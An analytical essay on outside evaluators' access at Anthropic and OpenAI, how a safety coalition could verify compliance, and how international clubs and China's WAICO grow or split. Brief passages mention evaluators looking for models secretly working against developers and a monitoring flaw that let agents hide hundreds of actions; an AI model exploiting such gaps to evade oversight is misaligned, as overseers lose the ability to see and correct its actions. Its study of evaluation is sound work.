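Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, says that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and can see about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions,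 which METR can dispute in public.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, has a narrow task and needs permission to publish.

A month later, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

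| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, much as risk staff have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Main limits | No customer data or model architecture | Advance approval for talks with many employees | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
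| Publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can prove it separately | Redactions, and nothing on models used only internally |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

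The assessors did win some useful terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Transluce takes no payment, will send its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers of the public version will at least know that something is missing.

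It is hard to say how much of this the Accord caused. Anthropic made its promise 17 days before the signing and now cites both the promise and the Accord. OpenAI cites the Accord but, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from that stronger commitment to the Accord's weaker one. The Accord asks only for an external auditor or evaluator and does not specify how much that person may see. If Mowshowitz is right, the Accord gave OpenAI a lower standard to cite. OpenAI may instead have needed more time to arrange secure access. The fuller assessment it plans with Transluce in early 2027 should help show which explanation is correct.

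Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting anyone when nobody forced it to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the decision to political pressure, and the announcement came in the same week as California's lawsuit. Either way, Altman copied a rival's promise within hours, which suggests that developers dislike looking less careful than their competitors. That motive may be enough to spread inspections through the industry, but it is less likely to spread long delays, which cost far more.

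### What a coalition would have to verify

Coalition members need to know whether each developer ran the agreed tests, whether it ran them on models it uses only internally, and whether it stopped when a result was bad. They also need to know that it was not training another large model elsewhere.

Evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic could answer many of these questions. They could not publish all the evidence, since Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training too sensitive. Rivals would have to accept the evaluator's word, but this may be an advantage, because an evaluator who reported only whether a company had kept its promise would reassure the company's rivals without revealing a lead that might make them hurry.

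Such reports are of little use if the developer controls what the evaluator examines. In the earlier example of linked agreements, partners needed about a 71 percent chance of catching a cheat. If a developer does ten large training runs a year and skips the agreed tests on one, an evaluator who examines one run at random has a 10 percent chance of finding the omission, and would have to examine eight to exceed 71 percent. If the developer picks the run, the chance may be zero. METR's assessment at OpenAI covers a single run. Choosing the largest run makes sense for finding dangerous behaviour, but it would not show whether OpenAI had followed a rule in the others.

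Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but it and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A coalition could make evaluators more independent by appointing them itself and paying them from a common fund.

Government institutes could do some of the testing. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) lists AI safety institutes among the meeting's results, and governments launched an international network of them in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises tested safeguards in ten languages and then AI agents, including whether the agents leaked sensitive information or assisted with fraud and cyberattacks.

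The institutes ran these exercises mainly to make their methods comparable, because small differences in test setup can change the score. A coalition needs comparable methods, since its members will not otherwise accept one another's results. But the institutes learn nothing about a model that a developer keeps to itself from a common test of one they can already use.

Some facts are hard even for the developer to establish. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. An honest company could therefore give an inspector all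 its logs without knowing that some of its agents' actions were missing from them.

Mengesha proposes that developers at least commit in advance to how they would respond to dangerous scenarios. A public authority would keep a register of these scenarios, and each developer, cloud company and government agency would file a plan stating what would trigger action and what it would then do. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if its trigger was met and it did nothing. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players stopped contributing when they did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though all of them wanted to avoid it. The Seoul frameworks may have the same effect because every company defines its thresholds differently.

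Someone other than the company would have to approve the wording of the bond's trigger, because a company that stood to lose a lot would try to write one that nobody could ever show had been met.

The evaluator agreements depend on access that a developer can refuse, and none of them covers a Chinese developer. A coalition that included no Chinese developer would have to rely on what it could observe from abroad. It could test the models that Chinese companies release and estimate the companies' computing power from chip purchases and the electricity use of large data centres, but it could not tell whether a company had quietly skipped a test or was already using a stronger model to build the next one.

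## Whether a small coalition grows or hardens into a bloc

A coalition that starts without any Chinese developer could still cover the problem if China joined later. Supporters of small groups expect outsiders to join over time, while critics expect them to form groups of their own.

### Why the order of joining may matter

Many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that this can be a sensible strategy, because the states most committed to cooperation can cooperate more deeply if they go first and admit the others in sequence than if they start with everyone.

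In an invented example, seven states want a rule on how long developers must test a model before release. They prefer 60, 50, 40, 30, 25, 20 and 20 days. Each would join only if the rule required testing for no more than twice as long as it prefers. If all seven start together and vote, they settle on 30 days, the middle preference.

Suppose the three most eager states start alone and agree on 40 days. The other four can all accept 40, so they join. They would still like a shorter period, but if the founders require a two-thirds vote to change the rule, four votes out of seven are not enough. The group ends up with the same seven members and ten more days of testing.

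The founders could also ask for too much. If they chose 50 days, the two least committed states would stay out. And if a simple majority could change the rule, the four latecomers would cut it back to 30 days as soon as they had all joined.

This reasoning assumes that states differ in how much cooperation they want, that the founders can tell who is committed, that every member follows the same rule, and that latecomers gain by joining. The example leaves out free-riding, so for AI the founders would also have to offer latecomers something they could not get outside the coalition.

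A coalition may not need to hold all its members to a single rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that for many problems, adding members need not weaken an agreement if members can set their policies at different levels. In an AI coalition, a state without frontier developers might only have to report incidents, while the United States or France would also have to supervise testing.

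Research on trade and on the European Union gives some further support to sequential growth. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups agree on less in their first trade deal because their members want different things, but they don't expect this problem in follow-up deals. The model in *International Unions* fits the history of the European Union, which integrated more closely as it admitted new members. The model also implies that a union has to limit the benefits available to non-members. Growth could still weaken a group that decides by consensus. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines this possibility for the world trade system.

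Critics of small coalitions worry about forum shopping as well as rival groups, since states may take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the answer they want. A government that dislikes mandatory testing could join a group that does not require it and say it was already cooperating on AI safety. Latecomers may also reject rules they had no part in writing, which is Ryan's objection to a coalition of democracies.

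### Two groups that try to stop the spread of weapons

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. The group published its guidelines in 1978 but did not meet in full again until 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

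In 1992 the members agreed on a much stricter condition. A state without recognised nuclear weapons would have to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors before it could buy a reactor or fuel from them. The group has since grown to 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. A member gets a say in the rules and learns which sales the others have refused. It probably also helped that the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged from the start, so joining did not mean taking a side in the Cold War.

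The Nuclear Suppliers Group made strict safeguards a normal condition of nuclear exports, but a Pakistani smuggling network still sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the members exempted India from the condition after the United States urged them to. India applied to join in 2016, but new members need every existing member's consent, and China has opposed India's entry.

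Consensus causes similar trouble in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. A consensus rule stops latecomers from weakening a standard, but it also lets any of them block improvements. An AI standard would need updates much more often than a list of reactor parts does.

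President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Its members work together to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their components. The United States founded it with Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. More than 100 states have since endorsed its principles, including Russia in 2004. South Korea hesitated for years, then joined the day after North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009.

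Joining the Proliferation Security Initiative is easy because it has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and each state promises to act only within its existing legal powers. The members hold joint exercises, and the United States has signed separate ship-boarding agreements with Liberia and Panama, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered. In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. American officials credited the initiative, though some people familiar with the operation said it was not part of the initiative. Governments keep most interceptions secret, so the initiative's achievements are hard to judge. China has stayed out and has questioned whether such boardings are legal. Its absence leaves a large gap because it is North Korea's main trading partner.

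### A public list and a club without a tariff

The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 with eight other countries and the European Commission. In 2000 the task force published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative on money laundering. Russia, which was on the list, passed a new law in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. China joined in 2007. The task force now has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies.

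Banks carry out much of the punishment. A bank that deals with customers in a listed country has to make extra checks, and may decide that the business is not worth the trouble. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its national income. Some of that fall may be due to the weak controls that got the country listed. The task force largely avoids the problem of members relying on each other to impose the penalty, because each bank has its own reason to be careful.

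The task force has got many countries to adopt similar laws. It is much less clear how much these laws have reduced money laundering, which nobody can measure well, and many governments with good laws enforce them poorly. Listed countries complained that a club of rich states was judging them by rules they had not written, but most of them changed their laws anyway. Latecomers will therefore sometimes accept rules they did not write, at least on paper, if refusing has serious consequences.

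The Group of Seven's Climate Club lacks this kind of pressure. The seven governments founded it in December 2022. It opened to other countries a year later with 36 members and now has more than 40. It shares a name with Nordhaus's proposal but has neither his tariff nor his common carbon price. Members discuss how to measure industrial emissions and what should count as low-carbon steel or cement, and developing countries can get help finding money and expertise. This work may make later agreements easier, but the club does not require any member to cut its emissions. China and India have not joined and lose little by staying out.

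### What separates growth from stagnation

| Group | Benefit of joining | Cost of staying out | Entry rules | Largest outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | A say in export rules, news of refused sales | Small for a state that exports | Published criteria, but any member can object | China joined in 2004, India is still outside |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Joint exercises and contacts | Almost none | Endorse a published statement | Russia joined in 2004, China is still outside |
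| Financial Action Task Force | A say in the rules, standing with banks | Extra checks and lost investment for listed countries | Published standards and reviews | Russia joined in 2003, China in 2007 |
| Climate Club | Technical help and advice | Almost none | Published terms, open to willing states | China and India are still outside |

The number of members is a poor measure of success. The Proliferation Security Initiative has more than twice as many members as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, largely because it requires less of them. The Financial Action Task Force is the only one of the four that got reluctant governments to change their laws on a large scale, and the only one that made staying out expensive for most countries. Four groups are too few to prove that this penalty caused the legal changes, but the Russian case fits that explanation well.

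Benefits can attract members without ensuring that they follow the rules. Wasil and colleagues report that the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban has 193 member states and helps them use chemistry for peaceful purposes. Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member, and the other members responded by suspending some of its rights.

Published rules help because an outsider can see what it must do to get in. Russia could get off the money-laundering list by passing and enforcing laws. India can do little to overcome China's objection without signing a treaty that would require it to give up its nuclear weapons.

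The largest outsider does not have to join at the start, but the rules must be ones it could accept. China gave up little by joining the Financial Action Task Force, since it also wanted to control illegal money flows. China would find it much harder to join an AI coalition whose stated purpose was to keep America ahead.

None of the AI coalitions of 2026 meets all of these conditions. The Call for Control and the Paris declaration are easy to join, but a state that ignores them loses nothing, so they resemble the Climate Club. The American-led Pax Silica could make staying out expensive but has no safety standard to enforce. An AI coalition could copy the public list by naming governments that do not require testing of dangerous models. Hospitals, insurers and cloud companies might then be more careful about models from those countries. This would work only if customers feared an untested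 model about as much as banks fear a fine for handling criminal money.

A coalition could also grow one subject at a time. Fort suggests that allied states are best placed to agree on safety thresholds, that a group including the United States and China could agree on incident response plans, and that a worldwide body could share methods for studying what happens inside models. China could then use the same incident response plan as the United States without first accepting an American safety threshold.

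### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

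The 29 founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. None was a member of the Group of Seven or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). It was still 38 in November, when La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* reported that China was inviting more countries to join.

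The organisation is only beginning to take legal form. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Russia's government accepted it nine days later, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date both the agreement and Russia's decree took effect, so it is unclear whether the organisation itself now legally exists or only Russia's acceptance has taken effect.

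China has given developing countries practical reasons to take part. President Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also promised centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather system for 30 countries, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics*. These would help a state with few engineers. But China has not said that only members will receive them, and the organisation has not announced a penalty for outsiders or a rule on testing frontier models.

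*Does China's world AI coalition change the global order?*, a JNS opinion article by an Israeli commentator, dismisses WAICO as a Chinese effort to appear cooperative. It contrasts WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier Chinese initiative that attracted members of the Group of Seven. The contrast is fair, though a bank can offer loans and contracts. The article also suggests that Pax Silica probably triggered WAICO's creation, but China proposed WAICO about five months before Pax Silica began. American policy may still have hurried the signing or made some countries keener to join.

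At WAICO's launch, António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). WAICO has more than a handful of members, but they make up only about a fifth of UN member states.

### Who belongs to more than one group

| Groups | Governments in both include |
|---|---|
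| Pax Silica and WAICO | Kazakhstan |
| WAICO and the Call for Control | Kazakhstan, South Africa |
| Pax Silica and the Call for Control | Australia, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Pax Silica and the Paris declaration | Japan, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| The Call for Control and the Paris declaration | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |

The split is sharpest between the American and Chinese groups. In October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* found that Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO. Kazakhstan had signed the American declaration three weeks before the Chinese agreement. It does not make the core technology it needs, so it has good reason to stay on good terms with both suppliers. Kazakhstan is forum shopping more for technology than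 for weak rules, since it also signed the Call for Control, a call for mandatory testing.

Belonging to both Pax Silica and WAICO need not be a contradiction. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* points out that Pax Silica deals with supply chains, while WAICO deals with standards, training and regulation. But the American government may not allow dual membership for long. Mint's *U.S. Asks Countries To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* relays a Reuters report that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of a related American statement that they could not also join China's framework.

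China has taken the opposite approach in public. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risked nothing by inviting it, since Trump was almost certain not to accept. Still, a government that has to choose between two groups may prefer the one that does not ask it to leave the other.

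Customers can also switch from one bloc's models to another's. AI Central reports that Chinese models' share of American companies' use of OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, rose from about 11 percent before February to more than 30 percent each week, with a peak of 46 percent. The US government's June order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models gave companies a reason to look at alternatives, and one start-up moved all its work to a Chinese model. But the order explains only part of the increase, because the Chinese models were also 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the best American ones.

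### Signs of one standard or two

Countries could also keep different rules that do the same job. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, examined 327 documents on AI from the African Union, the Group of Twenty and two Asian and Pacific groups. All four prioritized the same ten themes but used different methods. On biased algorithms, for example, the African Union committed to data that represents Africans, while the Pacific group APEC tested policies on a small scale first. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no single power dominates.

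This is encouraging for cooperation on ordinary uses of AI, but it is weak evidence about cooperation on frontier safety. The ten themes include education, jobs and gender equality, but not the testing of dangerous models. Documents also record what governments say they want, which may differ from what they enforce.

A better test would be whether two sets of rules stop the same models. Suppose an American-led group and WAICO each test the same 20 models and each reject four. If they reject the same four, the differences in their rules hardly matter. If only one model is rejected by both, each group would allow three models that the other had judged too dangerous, and the developers could release those models under the rules of the group that allowed them.

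Other signs of convergence would appear earlier. Regulators in one group might accept test results from the other, or the United States and China might use the same definition of a serious incident for their new warning channel. A Chinese developer might sign the Paris declaration or give access to an evaluator that American companies also trust. Any of these would be a stronger sign than another country joining both groups, because each would change what a developer has to do.

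Signs of division would include Washington sending its letter and making chip supplies depend on leaving WAICO, or WAICO requiring its members to use its testing rules instead of anyone else's. Developers might also start selling each group a separate version of a model, with different safeguards. The first sign of which way the coalition is heading will probably come from Kazakhstan, since it has the most to lose if either side makes it choose.
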